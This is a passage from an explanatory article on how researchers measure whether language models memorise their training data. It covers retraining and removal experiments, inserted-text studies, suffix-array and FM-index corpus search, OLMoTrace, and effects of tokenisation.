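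Here *x* is the text, *f* is a trained model and *M* is the score. Zhang and colleagues use per-token accuracy for *M*. They give the model the real text up to each point and measure how often its top prediction for the next token is correct.

Suppose a model completes two passages that each occur once in its training corpus. One is a list of latitudes at two-degree steps, and the other is a ship's log of the position at noon on successive days. Each has an ending of 25 tokens. Models trained with the list get all 25 tokens right, and models trained without it get 24 right on average, so its counterfactual memorisation is 1.00 − 0.96 = 0.04. Models trained with the log also get all 25 right, but models trained without it average only 9, mostly punctuation and leading digits, which change little from day to day. The log therefore scores 1.00 − 0.36 = 0.64. A continuation test gives the same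 result for both passages, but completing the log depends much more on having seen it in training.

Real scores cover a similar range. In a corpus of news articles, an all-caps report about employment discrimination scored 0.65 and a soup recipe 0.58. Two stories about stock options scored 0.036, because the website that published them reused the same text with different company names and prices.

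For each of three corpora, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. They needed many models because chance differences between two training runs are much larger than the effect of including or leaving out a single document. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document for memorisation. When they split the models into separate groups, the groups' rankings of the documents agreed closely once each group had about 96 models. The models went through their data 60 times, far more often than large models do, which increases memorisation.

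A text can score low for reasons other than being easy to predict. It may be so badly formatted that even the models trained on it fail to learn it, or copies of it may remain in the training data of the models that were meant to be trained without it. Among about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, those with more copies tended to score lower (correlation −0.39). A passage that appears in hundreds of documents can therefore score close to zero even if every model can reproduce it word for word.

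The same problem would affect a test of the land-and-water map. Retraining without GeoNames would change little if the model could learn the same positions from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model needs a text, researchers have to remove every copy of it, which is difficult.

### What models complete after the text is gone

Liu and colleagues tried this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, built like OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. Each model completed between about 77,000 and 176,000 of these sequences, depending on its size. The researchers removed the completed sequences from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

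They used four filters. The weakest deleted only exact copies of the 50-token sequences. The other three deleted any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with one of those sequences. The table gives the percentage of the removed sequences that the new model could still complete.

| Model size (parameters) | Exact copies removed | Shared runs of 20 tokens removed | Shared runs of 10 removed | Shared runs of 5 removed |
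|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 47.9 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 774 million | 40.1 | 9.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 40.1 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 40.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of the corpus kept | 99.95 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 69.1 |

For the 1.6-billion model, 40 per cent means about 61,000 sequences that it completed without having trained on an exact copy. The share fell to 8 per cent once the filter also caught shared runs of 20 tokens, so most of these completions depended on near-copies. The strictest filter removed almost a third of the corpus, so part of the last drop may have happened because the model had less text to learn from. But the filter for runs of 10 tokens had already cut the share to 2.6 per cent while keeping 98.4 per cent of the corpus, so lack of text can't explain much of the overall decline.

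After exact removal, the texts that retrained models still produced included surname pages, standard citations from a study-guide website and a definition of dyslexia. After the strictest filter, most were lists and repetitions, such as the times table, the alphabet and "Part 1, Part 2, Part 3". The researchers searched the corpus for text similar to a few randomly chosen examples and found near-duplicates of every one. They found no case where a model had produced an unseen text creatively.

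The list of presidents also survived the strictest filter, but it differs from the counting sequences because no rule yields the years 1801 to 1809 for Jefferson. The model must have memorised the names and dates from other text that shared no run of five tokens with the list, and then put them into the list's format.

The 40 per cent figure probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary prose, because the test used only the openings of web pages, where titles, menus and standard introductions are common, and the endings were only 25 tokens long. The effect appeared again when Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment while training a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The model completed 74.4 per cent of the sequences without having seen them verbatim. Its corpus was six times larger, which left more room for near-copies, but the choice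 of sequences may also have raised the figure.

### Assembling a text from altered copies

If near-copies can teach a model a text, somebody could teach it a text on purpose without ever including it. Liu and colleagues took three recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They made up to 2,000 altered versions of each and trained existing Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models further on these versions alone. They altered the texts in three ways:

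- They cut the text into overlapping chunks and filled the rest of each version with random tokens.
- They replaced tokens at regular or random positions with random ones, choosing different positions in each version.
- They switched letters at random between upper and lower case, so that "This is a string" might become "THIS Is A stRing". It reads the same but consists of different tokens.

Chunks worked badly. Most models failed to reproduce the text with 25 tokens per chunk, and only some succeeded with 100. Replacing tokens worked very well. The half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 learned to complete a text from versions in which every second token was random. Each real token appears in some of the versions, while the random replacements differ each time, so only the real token keeps recurring in its place. Switching case was also effective. Larger models generally did better with all the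 methods.

The altered versions together contain the whole text, so the experiment doesn't show a model inventing it. It does show that a model can learn a text that never appears in its training corpus as an unbroken run of tokens. Ordinary near-duplicates have the same effect to a lesser degree. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how well a statistical test could tell whether a model had trained on a given sequence, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test scored 0.90 after ten exact copies. It scored 0.68 after ten copies with about a third of their tokens replaced, which was still higher than the 0.59 for a single exact copy.

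### Memorisation after one exposure

Some sequences seem to show that a model can memorise a text after seeing it once. In a well-known example, the prompt for Pythia 6.9B is a fragment of a medical glossary that spells out AST, the abbreviation for a liver enzyme, and then gives the enzyme's older name, SGOT. The model correctly expands SGOT, then does the same for a second enzyme, ALT, and its older name, SGPT. The output occurs only once in the training data.

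Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, checked for memorisation using a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. According to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the work, a checkpoint from before the model reached the sequence in training could already produce it word for word. The sequence contains abbreviations that are common in medical writing, and the prompt supplies the format, so the model could put the rest together from parts it already knew.

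Testing an early checkpoint, saved before the model saw the text, takes less compute than retraining, but the result is conclusive only if the checkpoint reproduces the pattern. If it fails, the reason may be that it had not seen the text, or that it had had less training and was worse at predicting everything.

Huang and colleagues then looked at the rarest sequences that the model seemed to have memorised, which made up about 6 per cent of the total. They classed 54 per cent of these as templates and 21 per cent as variants of other texts, which a count of exact copies had missed. Another 17 per cent were number sequences or repetitions, and 8 per cent were combinations of common phrases, like the enzymes.

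They also tested single exposure directly. Starting from a Pythia checkpoint, they trained one model on the original data and another on the same data with new sequences inserted. When they inserted a sequence once, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could afterwards reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it, or 5 if they had shuffled its tokens into random order. They used 128 sequences in each training step, while Pythia's real training used 1,024, and recall got worse as this number rose. They also set the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to about twice its real value. The model would therefore probably reproduce even less of an arbitrary passage that appeared once in its real training.

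Even when a model has memorised a passage through repetition, it seems to store only the tokens it could not have predicted anyway. In another experiment, smaller models memorised 120 inserted sequences, and matching models trained without those sequences still predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly.

Memorisation may not always need repetition. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied sequences that Pythia models could recite although they occurred at most five times in the corpus. They estimated that training on other text weakened the models' memory of sequences with many copies, so the models needed repeated exposure to retain them. For the rare sequences, the estimated effect was close to zero, which would let the models retain them without repetition.

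Eichin and colleagues had removed code and repetitive text, so counting sequences are unlikely to explain the result. But they didn't train models without the sequences, and counts of exact copies miss near-duplicates, so some of their rare sequences may be like the enzyme example. They also could not reproduce, on their own hardware, 10 to 20 per cent of the sequences on an existing list of memorised ones. They suspect the cause is tiny numerical differences, which can change the top choice for one token and so prevent an exact match.

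### Inserting texts at random

Researchers who remove texts from an existing corpus can only study texts it happens to contain. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) instead decided in advance which texts a model would see and how often. They built eight main models, one for each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters), corpus size (100 or 500 billion tokens) and data version. The standard version was an ordinary web corpus, and the other also contained inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions.

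The researchers randomly assigned each text to be inserted into the corpus 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer different counts for the smaller sets of texts. Before inserting the texts, they removed documents that already matched them, so that the counts would be right. Because the assignment was random, texts with no copies and texts with 16 are on average equally easy to predict, apart from the effect of the copies. Any systematic difference in how well the same model handles the two groups must come from the copies. One training run therefore gives results for thousands of texts, and the standard models provide a second comparison.

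The first main finding was that a larger corpus dilutes repeated text. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly every task when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. Sixteen copies make up five times as large a share of the smaller corpus, so the number of copies alone is weak evidence of whether a model has memorised a text. Increasing the model's size had the opposite effect, and the 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models. The main models therefore don't give a simple threshold for the number of copies that a model like Qwen 2.5 72B would need, since it is nine times as large as the biggest of them and trained on 36 times as much text.

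The timing of the inserted texts also affected memorisation. In six more models with 1 billion parameters, the texts appeared only during one half or one quarter of training. When they appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, although earlier checkpoints had. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than it did when the same texts were spread over the whole run. This makes an early checkpoint harder to use as a control, because it may reproduce a text that the finished model no longer does.

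The result can also depend on how memorisation is measured. When Wikipedia passages were inserted four times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus gave them significantly higher probabilities than those left out. A test of whether the model could continue the passages exactly found no difference until they had been inserted 16 times. A single copy of the test questions raised accuracy on three of the question sets. One exposure can therefore have a measurable effect, even if it is far too weak for the model to recite the text, as models supposedly did in the cases that Huang and colleagues examined.

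Wei and colleagues also trained models on many differently worded versions of the same biographies, and these models could still supply the personal details. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded biographies did better than the one trained on exact copies, provided there were many copies. Models trained on reworded exam questions, however, failed to answer the originals. For one set of language puzzles, training on the questions in one format made answers worse in another.

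### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Few researchers can train hundreds of models, or even eight. Most substitutes save money by using something else in place of the model trained without the text.

*TRAP* (2026) splits the training data in half and trains one model on each half. For a text in the first half, the second model shows how a model behaves without having trained on that text. If both models were trained in the same way, the difference between them is correct on average, but it is noisy for any single text. Zhang and colleagues needed dozens of models before their rankings became stable.

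Another option is to run many experiments at once. Bordt and Pawelczyk fitted ten into a single training run, including a repeat of the removal experiment, by changing 1.8 per cent of the data. This only works if the experiments don't affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for that beforehand by running them as short continuations of an existing model's training, and found negligible interactions. Wei and colleagues checked the same risk by training three separate models, each with only one category of inserted text, and got matching results.

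If a developer has published checkpoints and the order of the training data, researchers can estimate memorisation without training a new model. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Suppose a model's accuracy on a batch of texts rises from 40 to 52 per cent between the checkpoint before it trained on them and the one after. Over the same period, its accuracy on texts it has not trained on rises from 40 to 45 per cent. General improvement accounts for 5 of the 12 points, which leaves 7 for memorisation. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had not trained on the batch, and that the batch had no effect on the model before it trained on it. The result is an average for the batch and doesn't show which texts the model memorised.

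*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how a model retrained without the text would perform by testing the trained model on unseen strings that are about as common as the text. This is reasonable in its experiments because the strings come from a known distribution. In ordinary text, frequency is a poor guide to how hard a string is to predict, since the list of latitudes and the ship's log from the earlier example each occur once but differ in difficulty.

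### The prior-aware metric

A metric from February 2026 needs only the finished model and a sample of its training data. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, start from the observation that some endings are likely almost anywhere. After "The murder was committed by", a model may write "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder. To detect this, they compare the probability of the suffix *s* after its real prefix *p* with its average probability after *c* prefixes *q* drawn at random from the training data:

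$$R = \frac{P(s \mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)}$$

If a suffix has a probability of 0.3 after its own prefix and an average probability of 0.1 after random ones, *R* is 3, and the suffix is probably just common. If the average is 0.0001, *R* is 3,000, and the suffix is specific to that prefix. A sequence counts as memorised if both *P*(*s* | *p*) and *R* exceed set thresholds.

To validate the metric, the researchers chose 50 sequences ending in names from a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained a small GPT-2 model on the full collection, then retrained it without each sequence in turn. The logarithm of *R* correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71, which makes the metric useful for ranking sequences. However, a test on 50 sequences and one small type of model is weak evidence for applying the metric to much larger models.

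Tiwari and colleagues then applied the new test to Meta's OPT and Llama models. In the largest versions, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that passed a simple probability test failed the new one. The 90 per cent figure is for four-token names, many of them of famous people and places, which needed a probability of only 1 per cent to pass the first test. The result for a set of 50-token endings is more informative. Each ending occurs with its prefix only once in the training data, and about 40 per cent of those that looked memorised failed the new test.

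The metric detects endings that are common everywhere, but it misses endings that are easy to work out from one particular beginning, which is a problem for numerical patterns. The continuation of the ten times table is very likely after its first rows and very unlikely after random text, so *R* is high even if the model is only counting. The same would be true of the enzyme names. Tiwari and colleagues partly allow for this by setting the threshold for *R* at the average value for sequences known to be easy to predict. But they note that this doesn't guarantee a fixed rate of false alarms, and a threshold set on ordinary sentences could be far too low for a table of coordinates.

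## Searching the training corpus

Researchers have to find every copy of a text in a corpus before they can remove them all or say how many a model was trained on. Because reading through a trillion tokens for each query would take far too long, search tools sort the corpus once and then look strings up in the sorted list, as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. Researchers can then check within seconds whether parts of a model's output occur in its training data, without training another model.

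### Suffix arrays

Programmers call the sorted list a suffix array. A suffix here is all the text from a given position to the end of the corpus, whereas in a continuation test it meant the ending that the model had to produce. The array lists all positions, sorted alphabetically by the suffix that starts at each one. For example, the corpus "the sea is deep the sea is cold the lake is deep" has 12 tokens, at positions 0 to 11.

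| Row | Position | Text from that position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | cold the lake is deep |
| 2 | 11 | deep |
| 3 | 3 | deep the sea is cold … |
| 4 | 6 | is cold the lake … |
| 5 | 10 | is deep |
| 6 | 2 | is deep the sea … |
| 7 | 9 | lake is deep |
| 8 | 5 | sea is cold the … |
| 9 | 1 | sea is deep the … |
| 10 | 8 | the lake is deep |
| 11 | 4 | the sea is cold … |
| 12 | 0 | the sea is deep … |

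All copies of a string end up in neighbouring rows. "The sea" is in rows 11 and 12 and "is deep" in rows 5 and 6, so each occurs twice. A program finds these rows by binary search, comparing the query with the middle row, discarding the half of the list that can't contain it, and repeating. About 40 halvings are enough for a trillion positions. One search finds the first matching row and another finds the last, which gives the count. A phrase with a million copies therefore takes no longer to count than a phrase with one.

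In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built such indexes for open corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens. The index uses 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its position. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, building the index took about two days on one machine, and counting a string took less than 20 milliseconds on average. A table of every five-token run in the same corpus would take up 28 terabytes, almost three times as much as the index, and couldn't be used to look up longer strings.

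### Predicting the next token by lookup

The counts can also serve as a very simple language model. The infini-gram rule takes the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus. If *c* is that run and *w* a possible next token, then

$$P_\infty(w \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{\text{count}(c\,w)}{\text{count}(c)}$$

Suppose the prompt is "beyond the lake is" and the corpus is the one in the table. The corpus doesn't contain "beyond", so the rule drops that token, leaving "the lake is", which occurs once, followed by "deep". The rule therefore gives "deep" a probability of 1/1 and "cold" a probability of 0/1. With only "is" as context, which occurs three times, "deep" would get 2/3 and "cold" 1/3, but the rule doesn't go that far because it shortens the context only when the context is missing from the corpus.

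Liu and colleagues tried the rule on human-written text kept out of the index. It gave the real next token a probability above one half in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for a model limited to five-token runs. Where the corpus contained only one continuation of the context, the rule was right 75 per cent of the time. It was good at finishing long words, set phrases and names, and bad at recalling facts. Almost half of ordinary text is therefore predictable from stored strings alone. The land-and-water map probably can't be predicted this way, because the longest match for one of its prompts would usually be only the last few tokens, which contain little information about where the point is.

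### A compressed index

A suffix array takes up more space than the text it indexes. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an FM-index, a compressed index that is also common in genetics research, and which here is 44 per cent of the size of the original text. The index works on single bytes, which in English are single characters, so one word is enough to show how it works. The table lists the suffixes of "banana" in sorted order, with $ marking the end of the word, and gives the letter that comes before each suffix.

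| Row | Position | Text from that position | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $ | a |
| 2 | 5 | a$ | n |
| 3 | 3 | ana$ | n |
| 4 | 1 | anana$ | b |
| 5 | 0 | banana$ | $ |
| 6 | 4 | na$ | a |
| 7 | 2 | nana$ | a |

The last column, "annb$aa", is the Burrows–Wheeler transform of the word. The index stores this column and discards the text, because a program can rebuild the text from it.

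The program searches backwards, so to count "ana" it starts with the final "a", which begins rows 2 to 4. The letters before those rows are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice. These are the first and second n in the last column, and they correspond to the first and second rows that begin with n, rows 6 and 7. The letter before each of these rows is a, so "ana" also occurs twice.

The index saves space by giving common letters short codes, which cuts the average from 8 bits per character to about 2.1, and by storing only every 32nd position number. It recovers the others by stepping back through the text until it reaches a stored one. This makes searches slower. Short queries take up to 0.4 seconds, and queries of 1,000 characters take between 8 and 25 seconds, depending on the corpus. The space savings let Xu and colleagues index 46 terabytes of text, including three snapshots of the web from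 early 2025, in 50 days on one machine.

The index also doesn't depend on any tokeniser, because it works on bytes. That helps with numbers, which different models split differently, but a search for "34" will also count the end of "1934". A search for coordinates therefore has to include the characters around them.

### OLMoTrace

In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released *OLMoTrace*, a tool that applies this kind of search to a model's answers (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It uses five steps to compare an answer from an OLMo model with that model's full training data, which for the largest version has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

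1. Find the maximal matching spans. These are runs of tokens in the answer that occur word for word in the training data and aren't part of a longer matching run. A span can't begin or end inside a word, or continue past a full stop or line break.
2. Keep the most unusual spans. The program multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
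3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each span, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine score that rewards a document for sharing words, especially rare ones, with the question and answer.

The second step favours both longer spans and rarer tokens. If a span has five tokens that each make up 1 per cent of the corpus, the product of their frequencies is 10⁻¹⁰. If a span has three tokens that each make up 0.001 per cent, the product is 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter span ranks as more unusual.

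The first step is fast because a single search of the suffix array finds the longest match from any given starting point in the answer, even when the full string isn't in the corpus. In the toy corpus, "sea is warm" would fall between rows 9 and 10. The text that shares the longest opening with it has to be in one of those two rows, and row 9 shares "sea is". In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds.

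In one of the paper's examples, OLMo correctly solved a competition problem. One line of its solution works out that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool found that line word for word in the data from the later stages of training. The same line could be part of the solution to many different problems, so the match is weak evidence that the model had memorised this one.

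### What tracing studies find

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, rebuilt the matching procedure for large batches and applied it to three models with public training data, including OLMo 3 32B. The longest match in an output averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, and 25 to 32 when the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document. Some outputs to ordinary prompts matched the corpus in full, but most of those were short phrases such as "Thank you!". In three of four combinations of model and corpus, the models reproduced about as much training text, or more, with no prompt as they did when given the start of a document. Most of the text reproduced without a prompt was licences, code and templates.

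*Mimir* (2026) checked a small model's output against about 141 million training documents and found similar results. Ordinary prompts almost never led to a match of 50 tokens or more. In two of the four groups of sources, many of the longer matches were number sequences, formulas, code and worked mathematics, which a model may produce without having memorised them.

A workshop paper seems to provide evidence against this. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) studied passages in which Pythia 6.9B gave every token a probability of at least 90 per cent, and which one might therefore expect to be memorised. They took 40 Wikipedia quotations on each of four subjects and had the model continue each one five times. They then cut the high-probability passages into overlapping six-token windows and searched for these in the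 Pile, Pythia's training corpus.

According to the paper's text, 30 to 60 per cent of windows had no match, but its counts range from 33 per cent for drugs to 75 per cent for nuclear physics, with 59 per cent overall. About a fifth of all windows repeated part of the prompt, which a model can do confidently without having memorised the text.

The number of misses is still suspiciously high. In the human-written text that Liu and colleagues used for infini-gram, the longest match in the Pile for the text before a typical token was six tokens long. At least half of all six-token runs in that text should therefore have a match, compared with 41 per cent of Pythia's most confident windows. Specialised subjects may explain some of the difference. Wuhrmann and colleagues suggest another cause: Pythia and the index use different tokenisers, so a string can be in the corpus and still not match. Repeating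 the search on a byte-level index would show how many misses are real.

### Matches by chance

The same comparison shows that a six-token match is weak evidence of memorisation. Any long text will share short phrases with a corpus of billions of documents, so *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) ignores matches of fewer than five words. A minimum length removes some coincidental matches, but to estimate how many remain, researchers need a baseline from human text written after the corpus was collected.

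Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, show why baseline text should date from after the training data was collected. They first tried the Pile's validation set as a baseline, because its creators had held it back from training. But a quarter of the sampled documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4 per cent appeared there in full. This overlap would have made copying by a model look normal, so they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's cut-off date.

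About 2 per cent of the ten-token runs in this newer text occurred in the Pile, compared with 7 per cent of those in text by Pythia 12B. On these figures, about two in seven of the model's matches would be expected in human writing too. The rest aren't necessarily memorised prose, because many of the model's longest matches were licences and standard code. Judging by its two sources, the baseline didn't contain similar amounts of Reddit-style code or licence files, so a better baseline would match the model's output in type of text as well as date.

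The match rate also depends on how the software picks tokens. Merrill and colleagues made the sampling less random by lowering the temperature setting from 1 to 0.5, and the share of ten-token runs with a match rose from 7 to 29 per cent. The model and training data were the same in both cases, so match rates from two studies are comparable only if the studies used similar sampling settings.

### What an exact search misses

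An exact-string search can miss text that is in the corpus because of small differences in punctuation or formatting. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, searched for passages from famous novels that were certainly in the corpora. Searches for 140-word paragraphs typically returned no matches, because copies of the same book differ in their punctuation and line breaks. Sentences of 10 to 16 words worked much better. Differences between curly and straight quotation marks also cause many misses, so *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) adds up the counts for both forms.

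An exact count is a minimum, and it misses even more if the index leaves out part of the training data. The index Nik Khah used for OLMo 2 doesn't cover the last stage of the models' pretraining. A count of zero can also come from a broken query or a server that is down, so Nik Khah began every batch of queries with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice* and discarded the batch if they weren't found.

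Reworded text is harder to find. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) built a search that also accepts similar words, insertions and deletions, and searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. They used it to look for 2,564 test questions in a web corpus. Exact search flagged 338 of them, and the softer search flagged another 36. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real matches. In 18 of these the wording was nearly the same, and in 11 the corpus had the same problem with different numbers. One test question asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus had a version with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by the solution.

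That is a small increase, but the method compares texts word by word and can't match "U.S." with "United States". It is even less able to detect full paraphrases and translations, so the 36 extra cases are little evidence of how often those occur.

Exact matching can do badly after small changes to a text, for example in computer code. Renaming a program's variables doesn't change how it works, and a model that adapts stored code to a user's request will often rename them. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, simulated this by replacing some of the repeated words in code fragments with random strings. They tested whether OLMoTrace could find the original among 100,000 snippets. Their score is 100 if the right source always ranks first, and a source ranked second earns half as much as one ranked first.

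On 60-token fragments, OLMoTrace scored 44.3, while a method that first looks for similar code and then compares many short pieces of it scored 89.6. Each renamed variable splits a long match in two, and the shorter pieces occur in many other programs. On seven-token fragments, which rarely contained a renamed word, OLMoTrace scored higher. The gap at 60 tokens may be somewhat exaggerated, because the other method's score seems to come from a mixture of renamed and unchanged code.

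### Availability and use

If a long, unusual span of a model's output occurs in the training data, the model could have learned it there, but the match doesn't prove that it did. The model may have learned the words from a paraphrase or worked them out, and only retraining without the matching text would tell these cases apart. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against reading the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in presenting this kind of search as a way to find out whether a model used rote memorisation to answer a question.

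Nik Khah's main experiment suggests that a model can make little use of text that is available in its training corpus. It measured how well OLMo 2 and Pythia models predicted the same 747 sentences from the middle of six novels. The two training corpora contain different numbers of copies of each sentence, so if the copies mattered, the model whose corpus had more copies of a sentence should have predicted it better. Within each novel, this effect was very weak. For the models with about 7 billion parameters, the correlation between copies and prediction error was −0.08, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

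Most of these sentences had tens of copies. Famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, were much easier to tell apart from altered versions, but they are common in both corpora, so the comparison between models doesn't work for them. Exact search misses reformatted copies, and the resulting errors in the counts would also weaken the correlation. Even so, finding 50 copies of an ordinary sentence in a corpus is poor evidence that a model has memorised it.

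One-word answers are especially hard to trace to the corpus. "Land" occurs so often that no search can connect one pixel of the map to a particular occurrence. A search could only look for the coordinate together with a place name or description. A hit would show that the model had access to that place's position, which supports Leo's side of the dispute about the map but doesn't settle it.

### Models with closed corpora

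Most developers, including the makers of the Qwen and GPT models behind henry's maps, don't publish their training data, but researchers can search public web text instead. For *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) collected 10 terabytes of web text from before March 2022 and compared it with the answers that GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models gave to ordinary requests. After excluding anything a model could have copied from the prompt, they found that between 7 and 15 per cent of the models' text belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also occurred in the collection.

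Some of these strings were rare, such as a fragment about the frequency of microwaves. Others were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". For comparison, the researchers took stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training ended. The median overlap was zero for all three, but the average for film reviews was above 7 per cent because some reviewers had copied. Of 135 reviews that overlapped with older text by at least 80 per cent, 122 were copies of earlier reviews, so a human baseline needs checking for plagiarism.

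Aerni and colleagues also asked the models for news articles about real events from before and after the models' training ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. This comparison uses the same model and the same kind of writing, so it is better evidence of memorisation than the overall percentages, but it used only 20 prompts of each type.

If the search uses a substitute corpus, a hit shows that the text was public and that the developer could have used it, though the developer may have filtered it out. A miss is very weak evidence that the text was absent from the real corpus, which may include newer web pages, licensed books or synthetic text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues searched open web corpora for passages that models had recited from copyrighted books. On average, 61 per cent of the passages had no exact match, although the models must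 have learned them from somewhere. Differences in quotation marks and page layout caused some of the misses.

Counts carry over from one corpus to another even less well. For Nik Khah's 747 sentences, the correlation between the number of copies in OLMo 2's corpus and the number in the Pile was only 0.15. A typical sentence from *Moby Dick* occurred about 100 times in OLMo 2's corpus and about 10 times in the Pile. Searching a substitute corpus can therefore suggest that a text was available to a closed model, but it can't show even roughly how many times the model saw it.

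If a model's training corpus isn't public, testing a different model whose corpus is public is often better than searching a substitute corpus. OLMo 3 32B has a public corpus of about 6 trillion tokens, which Barmina and colleagues have indexed, and anyone can ask it henry's 16,200 questions. If the map made from its answers had the same smooth continents as Qwen's, researchers could search the corpus for coordinates the model might have learned and compare regions with many matches to regions with few. The result would apply to Qwen only by analogy, but the counts would come from text the tested model was trained on.

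## Patterns caused by tokenisation

A corpus search can miss a string because the model and the index use different tokenisers. The tokeniser also affects the model's output, because a model learns from tokens and gets only indirect information about the characters inside them. Some of its errors therefore depend on where the token boundaries fall and have little to do with what the text means. To test for this, researchers keep the text the same and change only the token boundaries.

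### How byte pair encoding builds a vocabulary

A corpus of five different words is enough to show how byte pair encoding works. In this corpus "land" occurs six times, "lake" four times, "island" three times, "sand" twice and "dike" once. The vocabulary starts with the eight letters in these words. A program counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs. The most frequent pair is "l" followed by "a", with 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 occurrences. The program adds "la" to the vocabulary, replaces every occurrence of the pair with this new token, and counts again.

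| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | The five words after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + a | 13 | la | la·n·d, la·k·e, i·s·la·n·d, s·a·n·d, d·i·k·e |
| 2 | n + d | 11 | nd | la·nd, la·k·e, i·s·la·nd, s·a·nd, d·i·k·e |
| 3 | la + nd | 9 | land | land, la·k·e, i·s·land, s·a·nd, d·i·k·e |
| 4 | k + e | 5 | ke | land, la·ke, i·s·land, s·a·nd, d·i·ke |
| 5 | la + ke | 4 | lake | land, lake, i·s·land, s·a·nd, d·i·ke |

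If the developer chooses a vocabulary of 13 tokens, the program stops after the fifth merge. Real tokenisers usually start from single bytes and build much larger vocabularies, such as GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The tokeniser splits new text by applying the merges in the same order, so "lakeland" becomes lake·land.

The token "la" was created first, but the final tokenisation of the five words doesn't use it, because every copy has been merged into "land" or "lake". *LiteToken* (2026) calls such leftover tokens "intermediate merge residues". A model trained on these words would have "la" in its vocabulary but would not receive it as input until a user typed a new word such as "lad".

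### One string, several splits

This vocabulary can also spell "land" as la·nd, la·n·d, l·a·nd or l·a·n·d. The characters are the same in all five versions, but the model receives one vector for the single token "land" and four for l·a·n·d. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the split that the tokeniser produces canonical. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, but training normally uses only the canonical one. DeepSeek-V3 is a partial exception, because its developers randomly split some tokens that consist of several punctuation marks.

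Strictly speaking, the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits:

$$P(\text{string}) = \sum_{v\,\in\,\text{splits}} P(v)$$

The formula for continuation tests includes only the canonical split. Leaving out the other splits usually makes little difference, because models almost always generate canonical tokens, even when the prompt contains non-canonical ones.

### Letters inside tokens

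One example from Zheng and colleagues is counting the r's in "strawberry". If the word reaches the model as one or two tokens, the input doesn't show the three r's, so the model has to rely on what it has learned about how those tokens are spelled.

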